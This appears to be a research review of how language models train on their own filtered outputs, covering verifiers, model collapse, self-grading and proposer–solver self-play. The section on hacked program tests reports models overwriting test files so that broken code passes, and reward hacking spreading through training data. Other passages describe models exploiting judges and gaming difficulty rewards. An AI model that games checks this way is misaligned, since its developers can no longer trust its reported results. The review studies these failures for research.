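GRPO's advantage over filtering may be modest. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that training only on correct answers was competitive with GRPO. They attributed GRPO's main benefit to discarding problems on which every answer is wrong, which a filter that keeps only correct answers also does.

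### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-documented large run of this kind is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, and applied GRPO without first fine-tuning the model on worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that each update used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, which comes to about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 updates.

DeepSeek's reward had two equal parts. The first was for a correct final answer, checked against a known result or, for programs, by running tests. The second was for putting the reasoning and answer between the required markers. DeepSeek didn't use another neural network to score reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit such scorers during large-scale training.

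The score on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Using the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest level of another mathematics test, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

The answers also grew much longer, although the reward did not favour length, as the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became frequent only after about 8,000 updates. Part of the growth came from a higher length limit. DeepSeek doubled the maximum to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 updates, and both length and accuracy jumped.

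V3-Base's training text may already have included examples of this style of reasoning. DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in it contained many answers generated by OpenAI models. To test whether reinforcement learning works without such examples, DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version, so the method can work without them. The starting model still matters, however. DeepSeek's earlier attempts with two other small models produced no meaningful gains on AIME, because their answers got longer but more repetitive.

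Training R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU hours, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000, not counting the base model. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, which made the model awkward to use.

### From one model to the next

DeepSeek turned R1-Zero's output into training data to build R1, a more usable model. It sampled several solutions to thousands of problems, kept the correct and readable ones, and had people and another model rewrite them in a more natural style. It trained V3-Base on this small set and then applied reinforcement learning. DeepSeek next sampled from the resulting model, kept about 600,000 correct reasoning traces, added 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, and trained the original V3-Base on the combined set. A final stage of reinforcement learning produced R1.

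This is expert iteration in which each round is a whole training run. The AIME score was 77.9% for R1-Zero and fell to 59.0% after training on the small rewritten set. It then rose to 74.0%, 78.1% and 79.8% over the next three stages. Mathematics improved little overall, but R1 was much better than R1-Zero at following instructions and general writing.

The same 800,000 examples also trained smaller models, a process called distillation. Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on AIME after distillation, but only 47.0% when it was trained with more than 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning instead. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and the smaller model learns to imitate each one, whereas reinforcement learning mostly provides a single judgment of each long answer. Creating the examples took only 5,000 processor hours. Reasoning that a stronger model needed a lot of compute to find can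 therefore be used to train many other models with much less compute.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a more recent case, a model for robots and other physical tasks. After one stage of reinforcement learning, the model made four attempts at each question in a large collection. The developers filtered these attempts down to about a million reasoning traces and used them to train a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. That copy became the starting point for the second stage. They regarded reinforcement learning as good at improving reasoning but too resource-intensive for spreading the improvement across so many questions.

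Developers also train models on reasoning traces from other developers' models. *CHIMERA* (2026) used a large Qwen3 model to solve synthetic problems. The model's correct reasoning went into a dataset for fine-tuning other models, and the problems it didn't solve correctly remained available for reinforcement learning. *CHIMERA* used an open model because companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often hide their models' detailed reasoning.

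The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls sampling and filtering one of the most widely used but least documented methods in its field. It lists early examples from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, many of which used a learned model of human preferences to filter answers rather than checking whether they were correct.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trains a separate specialist model for each area, such as mathematics, programming and agent tasks. Each specialist first learns to imitate selected examples and is then trained with GRPO. A single model then learns from all the specialists by on-policy distillation, in which it writes its own answers and the specialists act as teachers on those answers.

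Developers now also use model-written reasoning much earlier in training. *K2-Horizon*'s developers (2026) generated reasoning for 250 million mathematics problems and created 259 million programming tasks to train this family of open models before reinforcement learning. They wanted to give the model kinds of reasoning that are rare in natural text, partly because research links what a base model can already produce to what reinforcement learning achieves. They left most of this data unchecked, without comparing the mathematical solutions with reference answers or running the generated code.

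## How errors in checking spread through the training data

Sampling and filtering works only as well as its verifier. If a wrong answer passes, the model trains on it and becomes more likely to write similar answers, which may pass too. The damage depends on how difficult the problem is and whether the model can repeat the mistake.

### From game rules to model judges

The table lists common verifiers, roughly from most to least reliable.

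| Verifier | Where developers can use it | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Game rules | Board games and many video games | Almost none within the game |
| Proof checker | Mathematics written in a formal language | Accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement |
| Program tests | Programming | Accept faulty programs that the tests don't catch |
| Match with a known answer | Mathematics and science questions with short answers | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected form |
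| Majority vote among a model's own answers | Short-answer questions with no known answer | Rewards the model's most common mistake |
| Another model as judge | Essays, advice and other open-ended work | Accepts answers that only look good |

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checking errors. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based matching accepts are correct, but it rejects 7–14% of correct answers. On general science questions, it rejects 42–65% of correct answers. Program tests tend to make the opposite error, accepting faulty code. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a faulty repair that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks. Answer matching can therefore produce cleaner data than program tests, but it requires a known answer, and a match doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound.

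The last two verifiers, majority voting and model judges, are much weaker. In one study, the majority answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 competition problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems. In another study, a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers on the same test and rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

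### AlphaProof and the limits of a perfect proof checker

AlphaProof, the DeepMind program that Silver and Sutton use as their main example, comes close to perfect checking. Its network has 3 billion parameters and trained first on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 proof steps that people had written in Lean (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*).

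Mathematics has no single starting position from which self-play can reach every problem, so AlphaProof needed a large supply of problems. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, usually producing several translations of each. AlphaProof then ran this loop:

1. The program picks a statement, favouring new ones and those that AlphaProof solves only sometimes, and randomly decides whether AlphaProof should prove or disprove it.
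2. A tree search like AlphaZero's tries proof steps. The network suggests the steps and estimates how many more the proof needs.
3. Lean checks every step. If a step splits the goal into several parts, the search has to prove all of them.
4. The network trains on the successful proofs and disproofs, and the program discards failed attempts.

For a hard problem, AlphaProof can repeat the loop at test time. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps, and AlphaProof trains on them until it can prove the original. On 258 past International Mathematical Olympiad problems, it solved 33.2% with two minutes of search on one of Google's AI chips and 43.7% with 12 hours. With test-time training, which used an average of 500 chip-days per problem, it solved 58.3%.

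At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. It took two to three days on each. A separate program solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal.

A Lean proof establishes only the formal statement, which may be a wrong translation of the original problem. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 in Lean if both are natural numbers, so a translator that picks the wrong type of number can turn a false claim into a true one. A translation may also contain contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. Before the Olympiad, the translator got 60% of 50 representative Olympiad problems right on its first attempt, but only a third of those in combinatorics. For the competition, experts translated the five problems by hand, after the judges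 indicated that they mainly wanted to see whether the system could solve the formal statements. In a side experiment, the translator got three of the five right.

Translation errors do little harm in training, because a valid proof of the wrong statement still contains valid steps. They matter when people take the proof as a solution to the original problem, or use the statement to measure progress. Hubert and colleagues had to correct errors in two standard benchmarks, and an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite reported 4,833 possible faults across five benchmarks.

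### A verifier that accepts 2% of wrong answers

Most verifiers also make mistakes about the answer itself. Let $p$ be the solve rate, $a$ the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and $b$ the share of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

$$\frac{ap}{ap+b(1-p)}$$

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. The next table applies it to 1,000 problems at each of four solve rates, with eight attempts per problem.

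| Solve rate | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7,200 | 16 | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 80 | 98.0% |
| 0.1 | 800 | 144 | 84.7% |
| 0.01 | 80 | 158 | 33.6% |

The dataset is 97% correct overall, so checking a random sample would reveal few errors. But two-thirds of the answers to the hardest problems are wrong, and the model has the most to learn from these problems. For 98% of these answers to be correct, the verifier could accept only about one in every 5,000 wrong answers.

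Methods that give rare successes more weight, such as GRPO, also give these errors more weight.

The example also assumes that the verifier is equally accurate on every problem and throughout training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a verifier without reference answers accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% from a strong one, probably because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot.

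### Random mistakes and repeatable ones

A model can still improve by training on a dataset in which two-thirds of the answers are wrong. Suppose the verifier makes mistakes at random, so that any wrong answer has a 2% chance of passing. If the model imitates the accepted answers exactly, its solve rate on the hardest problems rises from 1% to 34% in the first round. It reaches 96% in the second round and 99.9% in the third, because each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 50.

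Now suppose the verifier always accepts one kind of wrong answer, which makes up 2% of the wrong answers. The first round again produces a solve rate of 34%. After that, every answer the model writes passes, so further filtering changes nothing. If the accepted mistake is easier to produce than a correct answer, reinforcement learning may shift the model towards it.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses the random case using the difference between the two acceptance rates, $J=a-b$. If $J$ is positive, training gradually eliminates wrong answers, and noise mainly affects how long this takes. If $J$ is zero, training favours neither right nor wrong answers, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. In experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise, the direction of training changed at $J=0$, as predicted.

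Some models can tolerate a lot of random noise. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, which lowered $J$ to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of the rewards reversed, although the theory predicted only slower learning.

Repeatable mistakes are more dangerous. In a controlled experiment on arithmetic by Egashira and colleagues, also in the review, the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. A different trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because the model gained too little from using it. Developers can therefore predict little about how training will go from a checker's average error rate unless they also know whether the model can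 learn to trigger the errors.

### Training without a check

A verifier that accepts everything has $a=b$, so $J$ is zero and filtering has no effect. Errors from sampling and training remain, and they can accumulate from one generation of models to the next. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls the result model collapse. Rare content disappears first, and later the output has little variety and bears little resemblance to the original data.

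Suppose a phrase has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and each generation of a model trains on 1,000 samples from the previous one. The phrase has a 37% chance of being absent from the first set of samples. If it is absent, a model that reproduces its data exactly would give it a probability of zero, and no later generation could recover it. Real models also make errors because they can't represent the data exactly or because training doesn't find the best fit.

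Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation of the model on text generated by the previous one. Later generations predicted the original text less well and sometimes wrote text that the first model would almost never have produced. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the damage was minor.

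Developers rarely throw away their real data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small language models on children's stories. When generated stories replaced the previous data, prediction error rose with each new model. When they added the generated stories to all the earlier data, the error stayed level or fell. Models trained on equally large but entirely generated datasets still got worse, though more slowly, so more data alone doesn't explain the difference.

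In a simplified mathematical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, generation $i$ adds an error proportional to only $1/i^2$, and the sum has a limit:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\frac1{i^2}=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx1.64$$

Keeping the old data therefore limits the damage, but it doesn't follow that a model can improve by training on its own unchecked text. Keeping the data also protected some models less than others. In one that generated images of faces, the error still rose slowly.

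Selecting good outputs can do more. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a model to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices. Its first choice was within 1% of the right answer for 20.2% of matrices, but its 50 leading candidates included such an answer for 60.4%. Picking the candidate that the model rated most likely gave only 19.2%, so the model could often produce a good answer but couldn't reliably identify it.

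A new model trained on 10 million unchecked examples did worse than the model that had generated them. Training only on examples that passed an exact check nearly doubled accuracy, and imperfect checks helped too. Feng and colleagues also worked out how good a check needs to be in an idealised task with two possible labels and unlimited data. Training succeeds if the generator's error rate is below

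$$\frac{1}{1+b/a}$$

Above this threshold, accepted wrong labels outnumber accepted correct ones, and the new model learns the opposite of the truth. For the verifier that accepts 2% of wrong answers, the threshold is an error rate of about 98%. Wrong labels may do less harm on open-ended problems, because the wrong answers are spread over many possibilities instead of all agreeing.

A model can be better at a task without being better at checking it. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues had Llama-3 select among news summaries written by Llama-2. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its selections were about as useful for training as random ones. Llama-2's selections worked better, partly because it could choose from many more articles than it had originally trained on.

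In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (2026), Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues tested whether larger models could improve on their own text without a designed pipeline. They trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2 for three rounds, using a billion tokens of the model's own text in each round. Average scores on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0 for the smaller model, and from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6 for the larger one. In a one-round test on the smaller model, selecting text by its predictability to the model also failed to raise the average score.

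Nakamura and colleagues call these losses collapse. The losses are small for that term, but the researchers found no sign of self-improvement. They attribute the gains in other studies to human-designed pipelines with carefully chosen prompts, tasks and filters. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, since it didn't test such a pipeline.

### The gap between generating and verifying

Self-improvement without outside answers requires a model to judge its answers better than it writes them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap, the accuracy of the answers a model accepts minus the accuracy of all its answers. With the acceptance rates defined above,

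$$\text{gap}=\frac{ap}{ap+b(1-p)}-p=\frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{ap+b(1-p)}$$

If a model solves half its problems and accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, 75% of the accepted answers are correct, a gap of 25 percentage points over its original accuracy. This gap is the gain available from one round if training reproduces the accepted answers faithfully. The gap is zero if the model always or never succeeds, or if it accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

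Song and colleagues had each model write 128 answers per question and judge each answer once. They kept the answers the model judged best and compared their accuracy with that of the full set. They made this comparison before any retraining, which matters because fine-tuning can raise scores just by teaching a model to use the required answer format.

The gap was close to zero or negative for the smallest models on school mathematics. It was below one percentage point on factual questions at every model size tested. A model that doesn't know who wrote a book usually can't tell whether its guess is right, so judging its answers adds no information.

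A model may be unable to check answers even when checking is easy in principle. Anyone who knows the rules of sudoku can check a completed grid, but the smaller Qwen-2 models couldn't do so reliably. On 4×4 puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter version solved 8.8% and had a gap of 17 points, while the smaller versions had almost no gap. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may well have useful gaps on harder tasks.

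When one model wrote answers and another judged them, a more capable judge increased the gap and a more capable writer reduced it. When a single model repeatedly trained on its own selections, the gap nearly vanished within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The answers also became less varied, perhaps because the models had rejected rare but correct ones.

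Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that self-play with language models depends on this difference in difficulty. They therefore expect uneven abilities, with progress concentrated in tasks that are easy to check.

### Models that grade themselves

Majority voting is a way to run reinforcement learning without known answers. The model answers a question many times, and every answer that agrees with the most common one earns a reward. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show what this does to the model's probabilities. If the majority answer has probability $m$, fully optimising the reward for one round changes it to

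$$m'=\frac{m\,e^{1/\beta}}{m\,e^{1/\beta}+1-m}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous policy. With $m=0.4$ and $\beta=1$, the probability rises to 0.64, whether or not the answer is correct. If the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches 1 as training continues.

Rewarding a model for matching its own most common answer can help at first because that answer is often right. The rewards can also be more accurate than the majority answers they depend on. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of rewards were, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong majority answer and so correctly earned nothing.

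He and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters this way. At first, the model matched or beat one trained with the true answers on three sets of competition problems. Later, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Nearly every setting they tried eventually made the model worse, and the most stable combination still broke down after about 1,000 updates. A short experiment could therefore make the method look much safer than it is.

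Rewards based on the model's own confidence failed in other ways. Rewarding the total probability of an answer led to very short answers, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetitive ones.

Small datasets avoided the collapse, so He and colleagues recommend self-grading for brief training on a particular set of test questions. In an earlier study, training of this kind raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%, but Gupta and Joshi warn that the model may have seen the problems before.

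A little outside checking can help a lot. Gupta and Joshi report that training with Lean to check the majority answer averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training with true answers. In another study, supplying correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

Using a separate model as the judge may not solve the problem. Some judges approve answers that contain only a colon or an opening phrase. In one training run with such a judge, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

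### Hacked program tests

Tests provide a more objective check for programs, but a program can pass its tests without doing the job. It might handle only the cases that the tests cover, or overwrite the test file so that everything passes. This is called reward hacking, and it corrupts the training data because a broken program is labelled as correct.

Weak tests don't always do much damage. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short programming problems, accept 15.3% of samples that a larger set of tests rejects, although only about half of those are wrong on inspection. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, training with the weak tests inflated the reward by about 8 percentage points but left accuracy on other problems nearly unchanged. The share of wrong programs that passed didn't grow over 800 updates, so the model apparently hadn't learned to exploit the tests.

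Tests that the model can overwrite are much more dangerous because the same trick works on every task. In one experiment, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, ended up hacking the tests in 99.9% of its attempts and solving only 1.2% of problems on its first try.

Hacking can also spread from one model to another through training data. In another study in the review, researchers trained six models on reasoning traces, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the models began hacking within 100 updates of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without those traces, two of eight models learned to hack, and their performance levelled off. Filtering the traces with a trustworthy check before training could prevent the hacking from spreading this way.

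Repairing the tests is another option, but language models don't reliably write good replacements. In an audit of software tasks, 62% of a model's repaired tests rejected the correct reference solution. Running each proposed repair in an isolated environment before accepting it worked better, fixing 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for a total of $3.60.

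## Models that write their own problems

Even a perfect verifier can't help a solver that has run out of useful problems. In GRPO, a problem contributes to training only if some attempts at it succeed and others fail. With eight attempts and a solve rate of $p$, the chance of this is

$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8$$

This comes to 99% at a solve rate of 0.5, 8% at 0.01 or 0.99, and under 1% at 0.001 or 0.999. So when a solver trains on a fixed list of problems, the easier ones stop contributing as it masters them, and the hardest may never contribute. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave a model 3,323 theorems to prove. After 4 million attempts with ordinary reinforcement learning, the model had not solved 1,346 of them.

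People could write problems of intermediate difficulty, but they would have to keep writing new ones as the solver improved. A second model, or the same model in a second role, can write the problems instead. The model in this role is called the proposer, or in some papers the conjecturer or challenger. The solver attempts the proposer's problems, and both learn from the results.

### Alice and Bob

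The idea predates its use with language models. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) trained two policies, Alice and Bob, that took turns controlling the same simulated agent. In a maze, for example, Alice might walk to a switch, turn off the light and stop. Bob then had to undo the change or, in another version, start where Alice had started and reproduce it. The self-play is asymmetric because the two players have different jobs.

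Alice sets a task by performing it, so a task that Bob has to repeat is always possible. If $t_A$ is the number of steps Alice takes and $t_B$ the number Bob takes, the rewards are

$$R_B=-\gamma\,t_B,\qquad R_A=\gamma\max(0,\;t_B-t_A)$$

where $\gamma$ only sets the scale. If Bob fails, $t_B$ counts as all the steps left before the time limit. Suppose the limit is 80 steps and $\gamma=1$:

- Alice takes 10 steps and Bob also takes 10. Alice earns 0.
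- Alice takes 10 steps and Bob takes 25. Alice earns 15.
- Alice takes 10 steps and Bob fails. $t_B$ is 70, and Alice earns 60.
- Alice takes 30 steps and Bob fails. $t_B$ is 50, and Alice earns 20.

Alice therefore gets the most reward for the shortest task that Bob can't yet complete. Once Bob learns it, the reward disappears and Alice has to find another task.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also worked out what would happen if training reached a point where neither policy could earn more by changing alone. Alice would earn nothing, because she is rewarded only when Bob is slower than necessary, and Bob could then still improve. Bob also couldn't be slow at a task that Alice never set, because Alice could earn a reward by setting it. Bob would therefore take the shortest route between any two situations. The argument covers small, predictable environments and doesn't guarantee that training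 will reach this point.

In a simulated corridor with 25 positions, an Alice that moved at random helped Bob at first but later held Bob back, because random movement rarely produces a long journey. A trained Alice started with short journeys and moved on to longer ones, and Bob eventually did as well as a policy with a standard bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. In a maze with a locked door and a light switch, practice with Alice also helped Bob learn to reach a flag in far fewer attempts, though that comparison did not count the practice itself.

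### The Absolute Zero Reasoner

Unlike Alice, a language model can set a problem that it can't solve, as long as something else supplies the answer. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses Python to do this. Its system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, builds every task from a triplet of program $p$, input $i$ and output $o=p(i)$.

Suppose the program adds the two largest numbers in a list. For the input [4, 1, 7], the output is 11. Hiding one part of the triplet gives three types of task:

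- Deduction: the solver gets the program and the input, and predicts the output, 11.
- Abduction: the solver gets the program and the output, and looks for an input that produces it. The list [5, 6] would also be correct.
- Induction: the solver gets a short description and half of a set of input–output pairs, and writes a program. The hidden pairs test whether the program works in general.

Running a program is easy, but working out its input from its output can be very hard. The model can therefore produce difficult abduction tasks with little compute, and each is guaranteed to have a solution.

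Training starts from a single triplet containing the identity function, a program that returns its input unchanged. The base model first writes more triplets to fill a store of examples, without any training. Each round then has five steps:

1. The proposer reads several stored triplets and writes a program and an input that differ from them. For induction, it takes a stored program and writes new inputs and a description.
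2. Python runs the program. The system rejects programs that fail, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs.
3. The same model, now in the role of solver, attempts the tasks.
4. Python checks the answers, and each correct one earns a reward of 1.
5. Training updates the model in both roles. The system compares each reward with the average for the same role and task type, so easy task types don't distort the others.

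If $\bar r$ is the solver's average success rate on a task, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if }\bar r=0\text{ or }\bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With eight attempts per task, the proposer gets the highest possible reward, 0.875, when exactly one attempt succeeds, and no reward when none do. Writing tasks with a true solve rate of one in eight is risky, though, because about a third of them would produce no successes. For a true solve rate of $p$ and $n$ attempts, the expected reward is $(1-p)-(1-p)^n$. With eight attempts, this peaks at a solve rate of about 26%. More attempts move the peak towards harder tasks.

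Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three programming and six mathematics benchmarks. The table shows average scores before and after training. The overall score is the mean of the programming and mathematics averages.

| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics | Overall | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | +10.2 |
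| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | +13.2 |

Larger models gained more, and most of the gain was in mathematics, although the models had practised only on programs. Some of the gain may come from learning to reason at length and give a usable answer, as with the board games that Molfetta and colleagues used. The plain Qwen2.5-7B model rose from 39.8 to 46.8 with this method, almost the same score as the ordinary instruction-tuned version, which scored 46.7. The scores come from a single attempt per problem, so they don't measure what the starting models could have solved with many attempts.

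Absolute Zero's 7B coder model scored 1.8 points higher than Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best comparison model trained on problems selected by people. Part of that lead comes from starting with a model that was already good at programming. Open-Reasoner-Zero started from plain Qwen2.5-7B and scored 48.6, which is higher than Absolute Zero's score from the same starting model.

"Zero data" in the paper's title means nobody supplied tasks or answers for this stage of training. The starting models had already learned Python, English and a good deal of mathematics from human-made text. Zhao and colleagues also chose the three task types and wrote the instructions and the reward. The weaker Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on selected mathematics problems, and produced some worrying passages of reasoning.

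Training the proposer mattered less than the variety of tasks. When Zhao and colleagues prompted the proposer without training it, the overall score for plain Qwen2.5-7B fell from 46.8 to 45.4. The score fell to 43.8 when they didn't give the proposer past triplets to differ from, and to 43.3 when they used only deduction tasks.

### When difficulty is the only goal

Absolute Zero rewards its proposer based on the solver's solve rate, which the proposer can control without teaching the solver anything. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes two such strategies. A proposer has a dominant strategy if it can write questions with its preferred solve rate whatever the solver does. For example, asking for the result of a hidden coin toss fixes the solve rate at 50%. Absolute Zero rules out this simple version by rejecting programs with random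 outputs, but a program can also scramble its input so thoroughly that no practical solver could predict the output better than by guessing.

A proposer can keep posing one narrow kind of task. The solver eventually stops improving at it, but the proposer can still earn its maximum reward without either of them learning anything. In chess, the goal is to play the game better, so more self-play is useful. But a proposer that gets better at earning reward may only be getting better at finding strategies like this one.

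Proposers can also drift towards problems that are too easy. Liu and colleagues note in their paper on learnable information gain that Absolute Zero's proposer tended to write trivial variants of the identity function. They add that the performance of two related systems, R-Zero and Dr. Zero, peaked early and then declined.

### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey and colleagues designed Self-Guided Self-Play to keep the proposer useful over a long training run. They tested it on theorem proving in Lean, where the proof checker can check a proof of any statement the proposer writes. The 3,323 target theorems were machine translations of ordinary mathematics problems. The researchers had already removed those that another model judged impossible because of translation errors.

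The system has three roles, and all three start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that DeepSeek had already trained to write Lean proofs. The solver writes proofs and the proposer writes new theorems. The third role, the Guide, judges the new theorems and doesn't change during the run. Each round works as follows:

1. For every target that the solver has never proved, the proposer reads the target and writes a related but simpler theorem.
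2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Guide scores each new theorem. A high score requires a clear connection to the target, a simple conclusion and no redundant assumptions.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for theorems with a solve rate of 0.5 or less. The proposer trains on the product of two rewards.

If $\tilde x$ is the new theorem, $x$ is its target and $s(\tilde x)$ is the solve rate, the proposer's reward is

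$$R=R_{\text{solve}}(\tilde x)\cdot R_{\text{guide}}(x,\tilde x)$$

$R_{\text{solve}}$ is $1-s(\tilde x)$, but is zero if every attempt fails or the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. $R_{\text{guide}}$ is the Guide's score, from 0 to 1.

Suppose the solver proves a clean theorem in two of eight attempts, and the Guide gives it a score of 0.9. The reward is the solver's failure rate times that score, 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. A contorted theorem that the solver proves only once might get 0.2 from the Guide, for a reward of 0.875 × 0.2, or about 0.18. Multiplying the two numbers means the proposer needs both difficulty and quality, whereas adding them would let extreme difficulty make up for poor quality.

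### What the guidance achieved

To compare versions of the method, Bailey and colleagues tracked the cumulative solve rate, the share of targets that the solver had proved at least once. They fitted it with a curve that levels off:

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$C$ is the number of attempts so far, $R_0$ is the initial solve rate, and $A$ is the level that the curve approaches with unlimited attempts. $C_{\text{mid}}$ sets where the curve rises, and $B$ sets how fast. The estimate of $A$ is a projection, and it varied by about 1.1% when the researchers refitted the curve to random halves of the data.

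With the Guide, the projected limit was 67.1%, 7% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The method also proved nearly 10% of the theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. As the solver got closer to proving a target, it trained on more of the theorems written for that target. This is consistent with those theorems helping the solver reach the target, but doesn't prove that they caused the later success.

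After about 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts per target. This comparison favours the small model, which had made roughly 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on its successes. Self-play also beat reinforcement learning and repeated sampling from the original model, which are fairer comparisons.

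Removing parts of the system showed which ones mattered:

- Without the Guide, the projected limit fell to 65.5%. The gap is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in the fit, but this version was also behind throughout the run.
- With a proposer that never trained, the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem it could write. The result was worse than without the Guide but still better than ordinary reinforcement learning.
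- With neither the unsolved targets nor the Guide, the method did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The proposer still wrote plenty of difficult theorems, but they didn't help with the targets.

Most of the advantage therefore came from showing the proposer what the solver couldn't yet do. The Guide helped mainly by stopping a collapse that began after about 4 million attempts. Without it, more than 80% of the new theorems had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times their normal length. Proving any one part proves the whole statement, but the solver has to find a part it can prove among all the others, so such a theorem can be hard without involving any interesting mathematics.

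During this collapse, the version without the Guide produced far more solvable theorems than the full system, so a developer who watched only the supply of training problems would have thought that version was doing better. The collapse also began late enough that a shorter experiment would have missed it.

### How the solver can starve the proposer

The proposer's reward also depends on variety in the solver's attempts. If the solver writes nearly the same proof every time, its eight attempts all succeed or all fail, so every solve rate is close to 0 or 1 and the proposer gets no reward whatever it writes. Entropy collapse, the loss of variety in a model's outputs during training, causes this problem.

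Bailey and colleagues saw this happen when they trained the solver with CISPO, a method that compares attempts within a group as GRPO does. The solver's attempts quickly became less varied, the proposer stopped learning, and the final result was essentially the same as without a proposer. Training only on correct proofs of harder theorems avoided the problem. The proposer's new theorems also seemed to help keep the solver's attempts varied. The researchers suggest that CISPO might also work with an added reward for variety or a penalty for moving far from the original model.

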